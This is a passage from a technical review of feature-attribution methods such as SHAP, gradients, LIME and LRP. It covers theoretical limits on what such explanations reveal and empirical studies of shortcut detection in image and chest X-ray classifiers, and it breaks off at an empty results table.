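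The experiments are evidence that the usual way of interpreting SHAP and Integrated Gradients can fail on ordinary networks. They are weaker evidence that one method is generally better than another, because plain gradients and LIME did better on only some of the tasks.

### Questions the theorem leaves open

The theorem does not apply to linear models because they cannot change in one place and stay the same in another. Dividing a feature's marginal SHAP value by the feature's distance from its mean recovers the weight, which determines the effect of any change in the feature. The sign of the SHAP value alone can still mislead. If the weight is 2 and the mean is 0, a patient with a feature value of −1 gets an attribution of −2, although raising the feature would raise the output. A patient exactly at the mean gets 0 whatever the weight.

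A baseline close to the input also avoids the problem, because the model then has little room to change between the two. For $x^2 - x$ at $x = 1$ with a baseline of 0.9, the attribution is 0.09. Dividing by the distance of 0.1 gives 0.9, close to the true slope of 1. But this attribution is just the difference between the model's outputs at the two points, which the user could compute without an explanation method.

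Comparing attributions at two inputs gives the same information as comparing the model's outputs. With the baseline at ±0.8, the attribution for $x^2 - x$ is −0.64 at $x = 1$ and −0.53 at $x = 1.1$. The difference of 0.11 equals the rise in output, because the baseline average cancels. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then running the model repeatedly to answer it.

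The plain gradient correctly predicts the direction of a sufficiently small change, provided the slope is not zero. How small the change must be depends on the function. For $x^2 - x$ at $x = 1$, the gradient correctly predicts that lowering $x$ a little lowers the output. But the output returns to its starting value of 0 at $x = 0$, and rises to 0.24 at $x = -0.2$. An accurate gradient could therefore mislead someone planning a large change.

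Some useful inferences from SHAP also remain valid. If a model never uses a feature, marginal SHAP gives that feature 0 at every input, so a nonzero value proves that the model uses it somewhere. A nonzero attribution for a patient ID number is therefore a reason for alarm, even if the model is a deep network. However, it does not show that changing this patient's ID would change their score, and a value of zero does not rule out that the model uses the ID.

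### When an explanation narrows down the possible models

The family $ax^2 - x$ suggests a more general way to judge an explanation, which is to ask how much it adds to what the reader already knew about the model. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, turned this into a definition. They start with a class $\mathcal{F}$ of models that the reader considers possible, such as all decision trees of depth three. Seeing the model's output at an input $x_0$ leaves the models that agree with it there:

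$$\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}} = \{g \in \mathcal{F} : g(x_0) = f(x_0)\}.$$

Seeing the explanation as well leaves a smaller set, $\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}$, of models that also have the same explanation at $x_0$. Ruling out a few odd models is not enough. Günther and colleagues call an explanation informative only if the remaining set is less complex, as measured by its Rademacher complexity:

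$$R_n(\mathcal{F}) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sup_{g \in \mathcal{F}} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \sigma_i\, g(x_i)\right].$$

To compute it, one draws $n$ inputs $x_i$ at random, gives each a random label $\sigma_i$ of +1 or −1, and finds how closely the best model in the set fits those labels. A set of models that can fit any labels places no restriction on how the model behaves at those inputs.

For example, suppose the model is known to be a line through the origin with a slope between −1 and 1, and inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 1. For one random input $x$ with a random label, the best line's fit is $|x|$, which averages 1/2. Once the reader knows the gradient, only one line is possible, and it fits random labels no better than chance, so the complexity falls from 1/2 to 0.

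The definition shows that faithfulness is an incomplete standard. An explanation that repeats the model's output is perfectly faithful, but it leaves $\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}$ the same as $\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}$. The same is true of an explanation that depends only on the input, such as one that always highlights the largest feature.

#### Gradients

If the model could be any differentiable function with outputs between −1 and 1, its gradient at one point is not informative. Günther and colleagues prove this by taking a function that fits the random labels and changing it in a tiny region around $x_0$ so that it has the required gradient there. The region can be small enough to contain none of the sampled inputs, so the function still fits the labels equally well.

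Allowing a linear model a tiny ripple is enough to cause the same failure. In the earlier example, $x_2 + 0.01\sin(10{,}000\,x_1)$, the gradient at $x_1 = 0$ is (100, 1), although changing $x_1$ by any ordinary amount barely changes the output.

Limiting the steepness of the model does not solve the problem, because a gentle slope can still change direction immediately. Gradients become informative if there is also a limit on how fast they change. With one feature, if the slope changes by at most $\beta$ per unit of distance, then

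$$\bigl|f(x + \delta) - f(x) - \delta f'(x)\bigr| \le \tfrac12 \beta \delta^2.$$

The gradient therefore predicts the right direction for any step shorter than $2|f'(x)|/\beta$. For $x^2 - x$ at $x = 1$, where $\beta = 2$, this distance is 1, which is exactly how far $x$ can fall before the output returns to its starting value. For changes to $x_1$ in the ripple function at $x_1 = 0$, the distance is 0.0002.

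This explains why the proof is consistent with the gradient's success on very small changes. The gradient is always correct at the point itself, but without a limit on curvature, there is no way to know how far from that point it stays accurate.

A developer can also add information to the explanation instead of limiting the class of models. Günther and colleagues prove that a gradient is informative if the reader has a guarantee that it changes only slowly within a stated radius and also knows a limit on the model's steepness. Stability has a more definite role here than in the experiments on saliency maps, because a stable gradient covers a whole region. The guarantee must hold throughout that region, which comparing a few neighbouring inputs cannot establish.

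#### SHAP

SHAP is harder to analyse because it uses the model's outputs over much of the input space. For $d$ features, the SHAP values give $d$ equations in $2^d - 1$ unknown averages of the model's output. With 10 features, there are 10 equations and 1,023 unknowns.

Günther and colleagues prove that marginal SHAP is not informative if the model could be a decision tree of any depth. Apart from the model's overall average, the SHAP values at (1, 1) depend only on inputs where at least one feature equals exactly 1. A deep tree can therefore have almost any output in a tiny region around (1.01, 1.02) without changing the SHAP values at (1, 1), as long as its outputs elsewhere are adjusted to keep the average the same.

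The result holds even for generalised additive models, which are sums of one-feature functions, if those functions can be trees of any depth. SHAP separates the features' contributions in such a model perfectly, but only at the values in the explained input, and the contributions may be entirely different at other values.

Another of their examples has two features that are always equal in the data, like the readings of two thermometers. Marginal SHAP also uses inputs where the features differ. Changing a flexible model's outputs on those inputs can produce any SHAP values that satisfy completeness, without changing the model's prediction for any real case. Marginal SHAP could distinguish the three thermometer models only because they were linear.

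SHAP becomes informative if the tree has a known maximum depth. That depth limits how many regions the tree can have, and if fitting the random labels uses all of them, none are left to produce the required average.

The same division appears for two other kinds of explanation, anchors and counterfactuals. An anchor is a rule, such as "temperature above 38 and a cough", together with the share of cases satisfying the rule that the model gives the same label as the explained case. A counterfactual is an altered input that the model labels differently.

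| Explanation | Not informative if the model may be | Informative if the model is known to be |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Any bounded differentiable function, or a line with a small ripple | A function whose gradient is limited in size and changes slowly |
| Marginal SHAP | A tree of any depth | A tree of limited depth |
| Anchor that holds for most cases | A tree of any depth | A tree of limited depth |
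| Counterfactual found by a local search | A tree of any depth, or any bounded continuous function | A tree of limited depth |

An anchor with no exceptions and a counterfactual guaranteed to be the nearest are both informative for trees of any depth. Each describes a region in which the label stays the same. Practical programs search for a nearby counterfactual without guaranteeing that it is the nearest, so they do not provide this information.

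### How much the negative results rule out

Günther and colleagues go further than their definition supports when they conclude that "one cannot deduce any tangible information" from an explanation that is not informative. By completeness, subtracting the SHAP values from the model's output gives its average output over the population, even for a tree of unlimited depth. This average is a definite fact about the model, although it does not restrict the outputs at any finite set of new inputs.

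For a clearer example, suppose that an anchor holds for 95% of the patients who satisfy its rule. A new patient from the same population who satisfies the rule then has a 95% chance of getting the same label, however deep the tree is. Yet the anchor counts as uninformative, because a deep tree could place any given handful of patients among the exceptions. The definition concerns what an explanation guarantees in the worst case, so an explanation can fail to meet it and still be useful on average.

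The positive results are also limited, because any reduction in complexity counts, however slight. Günther and colleagues acknowledge that their framework does not yet measure how much information an explanation provides. A deep network may well have gradients that change slowly enough to satisfy the theorem but too fast for them to predict the effect of any change that matters in practice.

Some defenders of attribution would object that an explanation is meant to account for one decision, not to show how the model behaves elsewhere. Günther and colleagues reply that every practical method computes its explanation by examining the model at other inputs, so the explanation must carry some information about those inputs. This justifies asking how much it carries, but it does not refute someone who only wants to divide the difference between one patient's score and the average among the features,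 which SHAP does correctly by its own definition. However, anyone who defends SHAP from the theorems in this way must give up using it to support claims about nearby patients, recourse and future performance.

Molnar offers a more general defence in *Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?*. He uses the term "explainability perfectionism" for the view that nobody should rely on explanation methods until researchers have perfectly defined what they measure. He agrees with many of the criticisms, but mostly as guidance for future research. This is a reasonable answer to someone who rejects SHAP because "importance" has no agreed definition. It is less effective against Bilodeau and colleagues, because SHAP and the question in their theorem are both exactly defined, and SHAP does not answer that question.

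Other researchers want to redefine SHAP. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) reviews flaws in the usual definition and develops "corrected SHAP scores" to replace it. Shapley values depend on the value function, so a new value function could produce attributions that no longer sum to the model's output minus its average output. The theorem would then not apply directly, but researchers would still have to show that the new scores answer the user's question.

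The practical stakes are highest when an explanation is meant to help the person affected by a decision. Günther and colleagues point to Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act, which establishes a right to an explanation, and doubt that current local explanations would be suitable without further information about the model. Suppose a lender's score behaves like $x^2 - x$, where $x$ is the applicant's income on some standard scale. The lender could truthfully report that income contributed −0.64, and the applicant might conclude that earning more would make things worse. But running the model with a slightly higher income would give a higher score.

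## Finding shortcuts in image classifiers

The impossibility results describe the worst case. In practice, researchers have used attributions to find shortcuts that accuracy tests missed. Two image classifiers, one for wolves and one for horses, have become standard examples.

### A wolf classifier that looked for snow

To test whether LIME would help people recognise a bad classifier, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained one. They fitted a logistic regression on 20 photographs to distinguish wolves from huskies, using features from an early layer of Google's Inception network. They chose the photographs so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, the model predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of what the animal looked like.

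Twenty-seven graduate students who had taken at least one machine-learning course first saw ten predictions without explanations. Eight were correct, but the model had classified a husky in snow as a wolf and a wolf without snow as a husky. The students said whether they would trust the model in the real world and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same photographs with LIME explanations and answered again.

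| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the model | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or the background as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The change is large, but the study had no control group that looked at the photographs twice without explanations. Some students may have noticed the snow only because they had a second chance to think about the photographs. The study also didn't include a good classifier for comparison, so it can't show whether explanations would have reduced trust in one.

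Another experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues did include a better model, although it used text instead of images. They trained a classifier to tell posts about atheism from posts about Christianity, but the posts contained author names and header information that revealed which group they belonged to. The classifier was right on 94.0% of held-out posts but only 57.3% of pages from religious and atheist websites. A version trained without many of the misleading words scored 88.6% on the posts and 69.0% on the websites. People recruited online, who were not machine-learning experts, compared explanations of the two models on a few posts. They usually chose the model that did better on the websites, even though the other had higher held-out accuracy.

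This is direct evidence that explanations can help people judge generalisation. The task suited this use of explanations because people can easily see that an author's name has little to do with the content of a post about atheism.

### A horse classifier that read a copyright tag

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) describes a shortcut that nobody had planted. The paper compares two models on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs with 20 kinds of object. One was a neural network and the other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that computes statistics of small image patches and passes them to a linear classifier. The two were almost equally good at finding horses, with average precision of 81.6% for the network and 80.5% for the Fisher vector classifier.

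LRP, the method that passes the class score back through the layers, produced heatmaps that highlighted the horse and rider for the network but the bottom left corner for the Fisher vector classifier. About a fifth of the horse pictures had a copyright tag in that corner. Researchers had used the benchmark for years without noticing the tags. Lapuschkin and colleagues describe the classifier as using a Clever Hans strategy, named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching his trainer's reactions.

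Removing the tag from a horse picture stopped the Fisher vector classifier from recognising the horse, but hardly changed the network's prediction. Adding the tag to a picture of a sports car on a meadow made the Fisher vector classifier label it a horse.

Editing the images and running the model again gives stronger evidence than the heatmaps because it tests the model directly. The result would hold even if the heatmaps were unfaithful. Some versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) produce nearly the same heatmap whatever the last layers of a network do, so a heatmap alone could mislead.

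### Sorting heatmaps into groups

Looking through thousands of heatmaps by hand is slow, so Lapuschkin and colleagues developed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which groups similar ones. It works as follows:

1. Compute a heatmap for every image of a class and shrink them all to the same small size.
2. Link two heatmaps, setting $w_{ij} = 1$, if either is among the $k$ most similar to the other. Otherwise set $w_{ij} = 0$.
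3. Form the matrix $L = D - W$, where $W$ contains the links and $D$ is a diagonal matrix with the number of links of each heatmap.
4. Find the eigenvalues of $L$ and count how many are close to zero before the first large jump. This is the number of groups.
5. Assign the heatmaps to groups and have a person inspect them.

For example, suppose that three heatmaps highlight a horse, three highlight a tag, and $k = 2$. Each heatmap is then linked only to the other two of its kind. The eigenvalues are 0, 0, 3, 3, 3 and 3, and the two zeros mean that there are two groups. Real groups overlap, so the small eigenvalues are only approximately zero.

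SpRAy found four groups of horse pictures for the Fisher vector classifier. The heatmaps highlighted a horse and rider in one group, and hurdles and other parts of a riding scene in another. In the remaining two groups, one of upright pictures and one of wide pictures, they highlighted the copyright tag.

The tag was already known by then, but SpRAy also revealed a shortcut that people had missed when they manually inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes. The neural network needed square inputs, so Lapuschkin and colleagues had padded each picture by repeating the pixels at its border. For aeroplanes, this padding was usually plain blue sky. One group of aeroplane heatmaps highlighted the padding, and changing it had a strong effect on the network's output.

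SpRAy can show that a model treats some images differently, but not whether it should. Images with hurdles and images with copyright tags each formed a separate group. A person has to decide that a tag is irrelevant to whether a picture shows a horse, and may find hurdles harder to judge.

### Shortcuts in models trained without labels

Many classifiers are now built on a large model that learned to represent images without labels for any particular task. A shortcut in that representation can affect every classifier that uses it. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues, 2024) examines such models for shortcuts. The journal version is *Explainable AI reveals Clever Hans effects in unsupervised learning models* (2025).

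BiLRP, an extension of LRP, explains why a model represents two images as similar. It divides the similarity score among pairs of features, one from each image. For two photographs of garbage trucks, BiLRP attributed part of the similarity score from CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, to a logo in the corner of both. Two other models, SimCLR and Barlow Twins, relied on the trucks themselves. In photographs of people with fish, all three models responded to the people and not to the fish.

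Changing the test images confirmed that these features affected accuracy. A classifier built on CLIP identified eight kinds of truck with 85.0% accuracy, which fell to 80.5% when every picture had the logo. For the fish test, Kauffmann and colleagues kept only pictures with people in them and balanced the classes. Accuracy fell from 82.2% to 78.6% for SimCLR and from 83.1% to 75.6% for Barlow Twins. BiLRP had identified features that affected performance, but users could not have predicted from its output, even roughly, how much accuracy would fall.

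Another model used a shortcut too fine to see. It was a simple detector of manufacturing defects that scored each product photograph by its distance from photographs of products without defects. Heatmaps mostly highlighted the defects but also gave some weight to the background. To find out why, Kauffmann and colleagues added a step that converts the image into frequencies and back. This step does not change the model's output, but it lets LRP attribute the output to coarse or fine patterns as well as to pixels. Much of the background's contribution came from very fine patterns.

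This suggested that the detector would be sensitive to how the software resized the photographs. When Kauffmann and colleagues switched to a better resizing method, which removes some fine detail, the share of defects the detector missed rose from 4% to 26%. The frequency analysis worked because it could attribute the detector's output to fine patterns throughout the image. As with LIME and the sepia photographs, an explanation method can identify only the kinds of feature it has been given.

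*The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020) reported Clever Hans effects in defect detectors and similar models before Kauffmann and colleagues, who claim to be the first to show such effects in unsupervised learning. Every model in the 2020 study relied on the wrong features in at least some cases.

### Planting a tag, a stripe and a blur

Cases where heatmaps exposed a shortcut don't show how often people look at heatmaps and miss one. *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tested this by planting shortcuts.

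They used three tasks: placing X-rays of children's hands in one of five age groups, grading arthritis in knee X-rays from 0 to 4, and distinguishing ten breeds of dog. For each task they added a small hospital tag, vertical stripes or a blurred background to the training images of a single class. For example, the tag appeared only on hand X-rays from the pre-puberty group.

A network may ignore a signal even if it predicts the label, so Adebayo and colleagues measured each network's reliance with a spurious score. Let $\hat y(x)$ be the class that the network predicts for an image $x$ without the signal, $x + s$ the same image with the signal added, and $j$ the class that had the signal in training. The score is

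$$P\bigl[\,\hat y(x + s) = j \;\big|\; \hat y(x) \ne j\,\bigr].$$

If a network assigns 200 clean X-rays to age groups other than pre-puberty, and adding the tag moves 180 of them to pre-puberty, its score is 0.9. Adebayo and colleagues called a network spurious if it scored above 0.85 for a signal, and normal if it scored below 0.1 for all three signals and every class. This design makes it clear whether each network uses the shortcut, but it leaves out networks that rely on a shortcut only partly.

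They then computed maps with four methods: the gradient, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation. They used SSIM, the patch-by-patch measure of similarity from the randomisation tests, to make three main comparisons:

- **Known signal (K-SSD):** the spurious network's map of an image with the signal, compared with a correct map that highlights only the signal. A high score is good.
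- **Cause for concern (CCM):** the spurious and normal networks' maps of the same clean image. A high score is bad, because someone who looks only at clean images would see little difference.
- **False alarm (FAM):** the two networks' maps of the same image with the signal. A high score is bad, because the normal network ignores the signal and should have a different map.

FAM-GT, a variant of the false-alarm measure, compares the normal network's map with the map that highlights only the signal. Adebayo and colleagues treat an SSIM of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. In the results below, the range covers the first three methods and the number in brackets is for guided backpropagation.

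| Signal and measure | Hand X-rays | Knee X-rays | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tag, K-SSD | 0.65–0.67 (0.81) | 0.47–0.51 (0.76) | 0.71–0.79 (0.88) |
| Tag, FAM-GT | 0.46–0.56 (0.61) | 0.41–0.48 (0.63) | 0.73–0.77 (0.81) |
| Tag, FAM | 0.51–0.55 (0.68) | 0.45–0.47 (0.69) | 0.59–0.68 (0.73) |
| Tag, CCM | 0.35–0.39 (0.75) | 0.32–0.35 (0.66) | 0.39–0.42 (0.64) |
| Blur, K-SSD | 0.19–0.21 (0.13) | 0.13–0.18 (0.31) | 0.29–0.31 (0.35) |
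| Blur, FAM | 0.47–0.49 (0.51) | 0.33–0.38 (0.58) | 0.47–0.56 (0.73) |
| Blur, CCM | 0.24–0.29 (0.64) | 0.22–0.27 (0.67) | 0.33–0.38 (0.71) |

When the image contained the tag, the spurious networks' maps matched the correct map moderately or well, and the results for stripes were similar. The maps failed on blur, even though the image was blurred and the network relied on the blur. One difficulty is that a heatmap can only show a location. If it highlights the background, a reader might conclude that the network uses the scenery and never think of blur.

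The false-alarm results are more troubling. On the dog pictures, gradient maps from normal networks matched the tag-only map slightly better (0.76) than those from spurious networks did (0.71), so a highlighted tag was almost no evidence that the network used it. On the hand X-rays, normal networks scored 0.56 and spurious networks 0.65, a small difference in the right direction. Guided backpropagation had the highest scores both for finding the tag and for false alarms, as one would expect of a method that largely redraws the image.

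These numbers are hard to interpret because SSIM gives two blank patches a perfect score. The correct map for a tag is blank nearly everywhere, so a mostly blank map can score well even if it misses the tag. The correct map for a blurred background covers much more of the image, so a sparse map will tend to score badly. An appendix table that appears to make the same comparison under another name gives much higher scores for blur in the hand X-rays, between 0.49 and 0.92. The failure on blur is plausible, but its size is uncertain.

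### Concepts and influential training images

Adebayo and colleagues also tested two kinds of explanation that don't produce heatmaps. Testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV) measures how strongly a class depends on a concept that the user chooses. The user collects images that show the concept, such as X-rays with a tag, and other images that don't. A linear classifier then learns to separate the network's internal activations for the two sets, and its weight vector $v$ serves as the direction of the concept. For an image with activations $h$, the sensitivity of the score $f_k$ for class $k$ is

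$$\nabla_h f_k(h) \cdot v.$$

If the gradient is (3, −1) and the concept direction is (0.6, 0.8), the sensitivity is 1.8 − 0.8 = 1, so moving the activations slightly towards the concept would raise the class score. The TCAV score is the share of the class's images with positive sensitivity.

For the hand X-rays, the concepts included the planted signals as well as the wrist and several finger joints, which a radiologist had marked. When Adebayo and colleagues tested for the planted signals, TCAV detected the tag and the stripes but not the blur. It also gave fewer false alarms than the heatmaps. The scores for the anatomical concepts did not differ significantly between normal and spurious networks. This doesn't prove that the scores were the same, but someone who had not thought to test for a tag would have had no warning.

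Another method, ACE, tries to find concepts automatically by cutting images into segments. It would avoid the need to guess the shortcut, but the segmentation isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples and did not work for stripes or blur.

Adebayo and colleagues also ranked training images by their effect on a prediction, using the influence functions that Ghorbani and colleagues had tested on flowers. These functions estimate how the loss $\ell$, a measure of the model's error, on a test image $x_t$ would change if a training image $x_i$ had slightly more weight in training:

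$$I(x_t, x_i) = -\nabla_\theta \ell(x_t)^\top H^{-1} \nabla_\theta \ell(x_i),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. Consider a model that predicts the same number $\theta$ for everything, with loss $\tfrac12(y - \theta)^2$. If the training values are 0, 0 and 3, the best prediction is 1. For a test value of 2, the gradient is −1, the gradient for the training value 3 is −2, and $H = 1$, so the influence is −2. Giving the value 3 more weight would reduce the test error.

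These estimates can be inaccurate for deep networks. Adebayo and colleagues therefore trained a linear model to imitate each network and computed the influences for the linear model instead. Its outputs had a correlation of 0.87 with the original network's. When a test image contained the planted signal, more of the top-ranked training images contained it too. But a user would have to choose a test image with the signal and then notice what the training images had in common.

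One common check would have made a defective network look better. It measures the share of the most influential training images that belong to the same class as the test image, on the assumption that a good model will find similar examples. This share rose in the spurious networks because the signal appeared in only one class.

### What people did with the explanations

Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 people to rate whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half had trained a machine-learning model before, and some were told about possible spurious signals. Participants saw SmoothGrad maps, TCAV scores, influential training images or, in the control condition, only the model's predictions. The table gives the median ratings.

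| Explanation | Not told, normal model | Not told, spurious model | Told, normal model | Told, spurious model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that no method was effective for participants who had not been told what to look for. With each type of explanation, these participants gave the spurious model a median rating of 3, the middle of the scale, so they did not reject it. However, this was one point lower than the median with predictions alone, and the paper marks these results as statistically significant. With SmoothGrad and TCAV, it was also lower than the median for the normal model.

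The explanations made people more doubtful but did not lead them to reject the spurious model. Participants who saw influential images gave both models the same rating, which looks more like general caution than detection. Only participants who knew about the possible signals and saw TCAV scores gave the spurious model a median rating below 3.

### Whether clean images can reveal a shortcut

The cause-for-concern scores do not establish the most far-reaching claim by Adebayo and colleagues, that maps of clean images give no useful warning of an unknown shortcut. For the tag, every method except guided backpropagation scored between 0.32 and 0.42, which is weak similarity on the paper's own scale. So the maps from spurious and normal networks looked different even when the image had no tag.

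A difference between the maps of a normal and a spurious network helps detect a shortcut only if the shortcut caused it. Two normal networks trained from different random starting points may also have different maps. If two normal networks typically have a similarity of 0.8, a score of 0.37 between a normal and a spurious network means the shortcut has changed the maps noticeably, but the score has no diagnostic value if normal networks also average about 0.37. Adebayo and colleagues trained five networks of each kind, so they could have made this comparison, but their tables don't include it.

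A similarity score can miss a small change that always occurs in the same place, so the maps could distinguish spurious networks from normal ones even if the average scores were equal. Suppose that each map consists of 1,000 pixels of random noise with standard deviation 1, and that every spurious network adds 0.3 to the same 100 pixels. The average correlation between two maps is below 0.01 whichever kinds of network they come from. But the average of those 100 pixels is about 0 for a normal network and 0.3 for a spurious one, with a standard deviation of 0.1 in both cases. A cut-off of 0.15 would identify the kind of network correctly 93% of the time.

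In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) tested whether a machine could learn such a pattern. They planted one of three signals (a small square, a stripe, or random noise covering the whole image) in images from dSprites and 3dshapes, two collections of simple computer-generated shapes. For each signal, they trained 100 networks that relied on it and 100 that did not. They then trained a classifier on explanations from 70 networks of each kind, labelled by kind. The explainer divergence score is the classifier's accuracy on explanations from the remaining 60 networks, so 50% is chance.

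| Images and explanation | Square | Stripe | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites, Integrated Gradients | 79.9% | 83.1% | 71.7% |
| dSprites, influential images | 88.7% | 88.1% | 79.5% |
| dSprites, concepts | 71.5% | 70.7% | 74.4% |
| 3dshapes, Integrated Gradients | 100% | 99.6% | 98.7% |
| 3dshapes, influential images | 67.5% | 86.7% | 70.3% |
| 3dshapes, concepts | 59.5% | 72.0% | 56.9% |

Maps for clean images can contain evidence of a shortcut. From Integrated Gradients maps for clean images of the class that had the signal in training, the classifier identified the kind of network 84 to 90% of the time on dSprites and at least 99% of the time on 3dshapes. On 3dshapes it did nearly as well with clean images of the other classes, although Cardozo and colleagues could see no obvious sign of the shortcut in those maps.

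Cause-for-concern scores on 3dshapes were 0.81 to 0.85, which would count as high similarity, yet the classifier was almost always right. In a test with artificial heatmaps, an ideal explanation scored 0.991 and pure noise scored 0.996, so the measure can't show how much information the maps contain.

This still doesn't mean that a user could find an unknown shortcut. The classifier was trained on explanations of 140 networks with the same planted signal, labelled by whether each network relied on it. Anyone able to prepare that training set would already know the shortcut, and could add it to some images and compute the spurious score instead. A fairer test of unknown shortcuts would train the classifier on explanations of networks with planted squares and stripes, then test whether it detects reliance on noise.

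The classifier may also have recognised something other than the shortcut. The two kinds of network were trained differently, which could leave traces in their maps that have little to do with how much the networks rely on the signal. The classifier's success on clean images of unrelated classes makes this a serious possibility. Giving a second classifier only the networks' outputs would show whether the explanations added any information.

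### Why attributions found some shortcuts and missed others

The successes and failures are consistent once one looks at what people had in front of them.

| Case | Shortcut present in the images examined | Visible as a region of the map | Independent check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snow and wolves | Yes | Yes | Built into the training photographs |
| Copyright tag and horses | Yes | Yes | Removing the tag and adding it elsewhere |
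| Padding and aeroplanes | Yes | Yes, after clustering | Changing the padding |
| Planted tag, tagged images | Yes | Yes, but also in normal networks | Spurious score |
| Planted tag, clean images | No | No | Spurious score |
| Planted blur | Yes | Not reliably | Spurious score |

A heatmap can highlight a tag only if the image contains one, so the choice of images matters. If a fifth of the horse pictures have tags, a person who looks at ten random ones has an 89% chance of seeing at least one tag. If a shortcut appears in only 1% of pictures, a person who looks at 100 random ones still has a 37% chance of missing it. Clustering helps because a computer can go through the whole dataset, but it cannot find a shortcut that the dataset doesn't contain. Sensible-looking heatmaps are therefore weak evidence that a model has no shortcuts.

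A person also has to be able to recognise the shortcut as irrelevant. This is easy with snow, author names and copyright tags, but harder with blur and fine image detail, where a pixel heatmap gives little help. The frequency analysis of the defect detector was more informative, but someone first had to suspect that frequency mattered.

Finally, an intervention has to confirm the suspicion, because heatmaps of normal networks can highlight a tag too. Adding the tag to the sports car provided the confirmation that the heatmap could not. The intervention works without a heatmap, but the heatmap suggests which of the many possible edits to try. Nobody had thought of testing the horse classifier for copyright tags until a heatmap highlighted the corner of a picture.

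Confirming that a classifier uses a shortcut does not show how much accuracy it will lose on new data. The horse classifier will probably miss some horses in photographs without tags. However, four fifths of the benchmark's horse pictures also had no tag, and the model may have recognised many of those by their hurdles and riders.

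## Chest X-ray classifiers at new hospitals

Researchers can directly test whether saliency maps help to predict failure on new data, because they can train a network on X-rays from one hospital and measure its performance at another. Hospitals differ in their equipment, their patients and how staff position those patients, so a network may learn to recognise the hospital instead of the disease. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2021), DeGrave, Janizek and Lee concluded that COVID-19 detectors had done this. Part of their evidence was that saliency maps did not highlight the features an expert would use in a diagnosis.

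That argument assumes that models with good maps also perform well elsewhere. Viviano, Simpson and colleagues started from the same assumption in *Saliency Is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization* (2019; final version 2021), but came to doubt it.

### Training networks to use the right part of the image

Viviano and colleagues worked with images that came with a mask, an outline of the region that matters for the prediction. They trained networks to ignore everything outside the mask. If good maps and good generalisation go together, this training should improve both. They compared ordinary training with five alternatives:

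- Masked training shuffles the pixels outside the mask, so the network never sees a real background.
- ActDiff gives the network each image with and without a shuffled background and penalises any difference between its internal activations for the two.
- Adversarial training adds a second network that tries to tell from the activations whether the background was shuffled, and rewards the classifier for making this impossible.
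- GradMask and Right for the Right Reasons (RRR) penalise the gradient outside the mask, so they act directly on a saliency map.

In its simplest form, the gradient penalty adds this term to the training loss:

$$\lambda \sum_{i \text{ outside the mask}} \left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\right)^2.$$

Suppose $x_1$ is inside the mask, $x_2$ is outside it, and the two are always equal in the training data. The models $2x_1$ and $2x_2$ then fit equally well, but the penalty is 0 for $2x_1$ and $4\lambda$ for $2x_2$, so training will favour $2x_1$.

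Viviano and colleagues measured performance by AUROC, the probability that the network gives a random positive case a higher score than a random negative one. Random guessing gives 0.5, and ranking every pair wrongly gives 0. To score a map, they kept as many of its top-rated pixels as the mask contains, then divided the number of pixels in both the kept set and the mask by the number in at least one of them. If a fraction $q$ of the kept pixels is inside the mask, this overlap is $q/(2-q)$, so an overlap of 0.33 means that about half the kept pixels are inside the mask.

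The first task was to tell whether an artificial image contained one cross or two. In the training images, a small box appeared in the bottom left corner when there was one cross and in the bottom right when there were two. The test images had the boxes the other way round. Ordinary training produced networks that relied on the box and had an AUROC of 0 on the test images. All the alternative training methods prevented this, although GradMask and RRR never reached the best possible performance.

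Networks with better maps also generalised better on this task, with one exception. The networks with masked training generalised well, but their Integrated Gradients maps still highlighted the box.

### Two X-ray tasks with a planted correlation

The task on real X-rays was to detect an enlarged heart. The images came from two collections, PadChest in Spain and ChestX-ray14 from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). In the training data, 90% of the sick patients came from PadChest and 90% of the healthy ones from the NIH. The test data reversed these proportions. The mask was a circle that excluded the edges of the image, where the two collections differ.

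A network that recognised only the collection would have an AUROC of 0.10 on the test data. It would score PadChest patients higher, but PadChest supplied 10% of the sick patients and 90% of the healthy ones. A sick patient would therefore outrank a healthy one in 1% of pairs and tie in 18%, and ties count as half. Ordinary training gave an AUROC of 0.70, compared with 0.93 when Viviano and colleagues removed the correlation, so the network had learned a lot about hearts as well as something about the collections.

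The other task was to detect pneumonia, and the planted correlation was with the view, meaning whether the X-ray beam passes through the patient from front to back or back to front. Radiologists had drawn boxes around the signs of pneumonia, and these boxes served as masks. Ordinary training gave an AUROC of 0.20, compared with 0.76 without the correlation, so the network must have relied heavily on the view.

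The table gives averages over ten training runs, with the overlap calculated from Integrated Gradients maps.

| Training | Heart, AUROC | Heart, overlap | Pneumonia, AUROC | Pneumonia, overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
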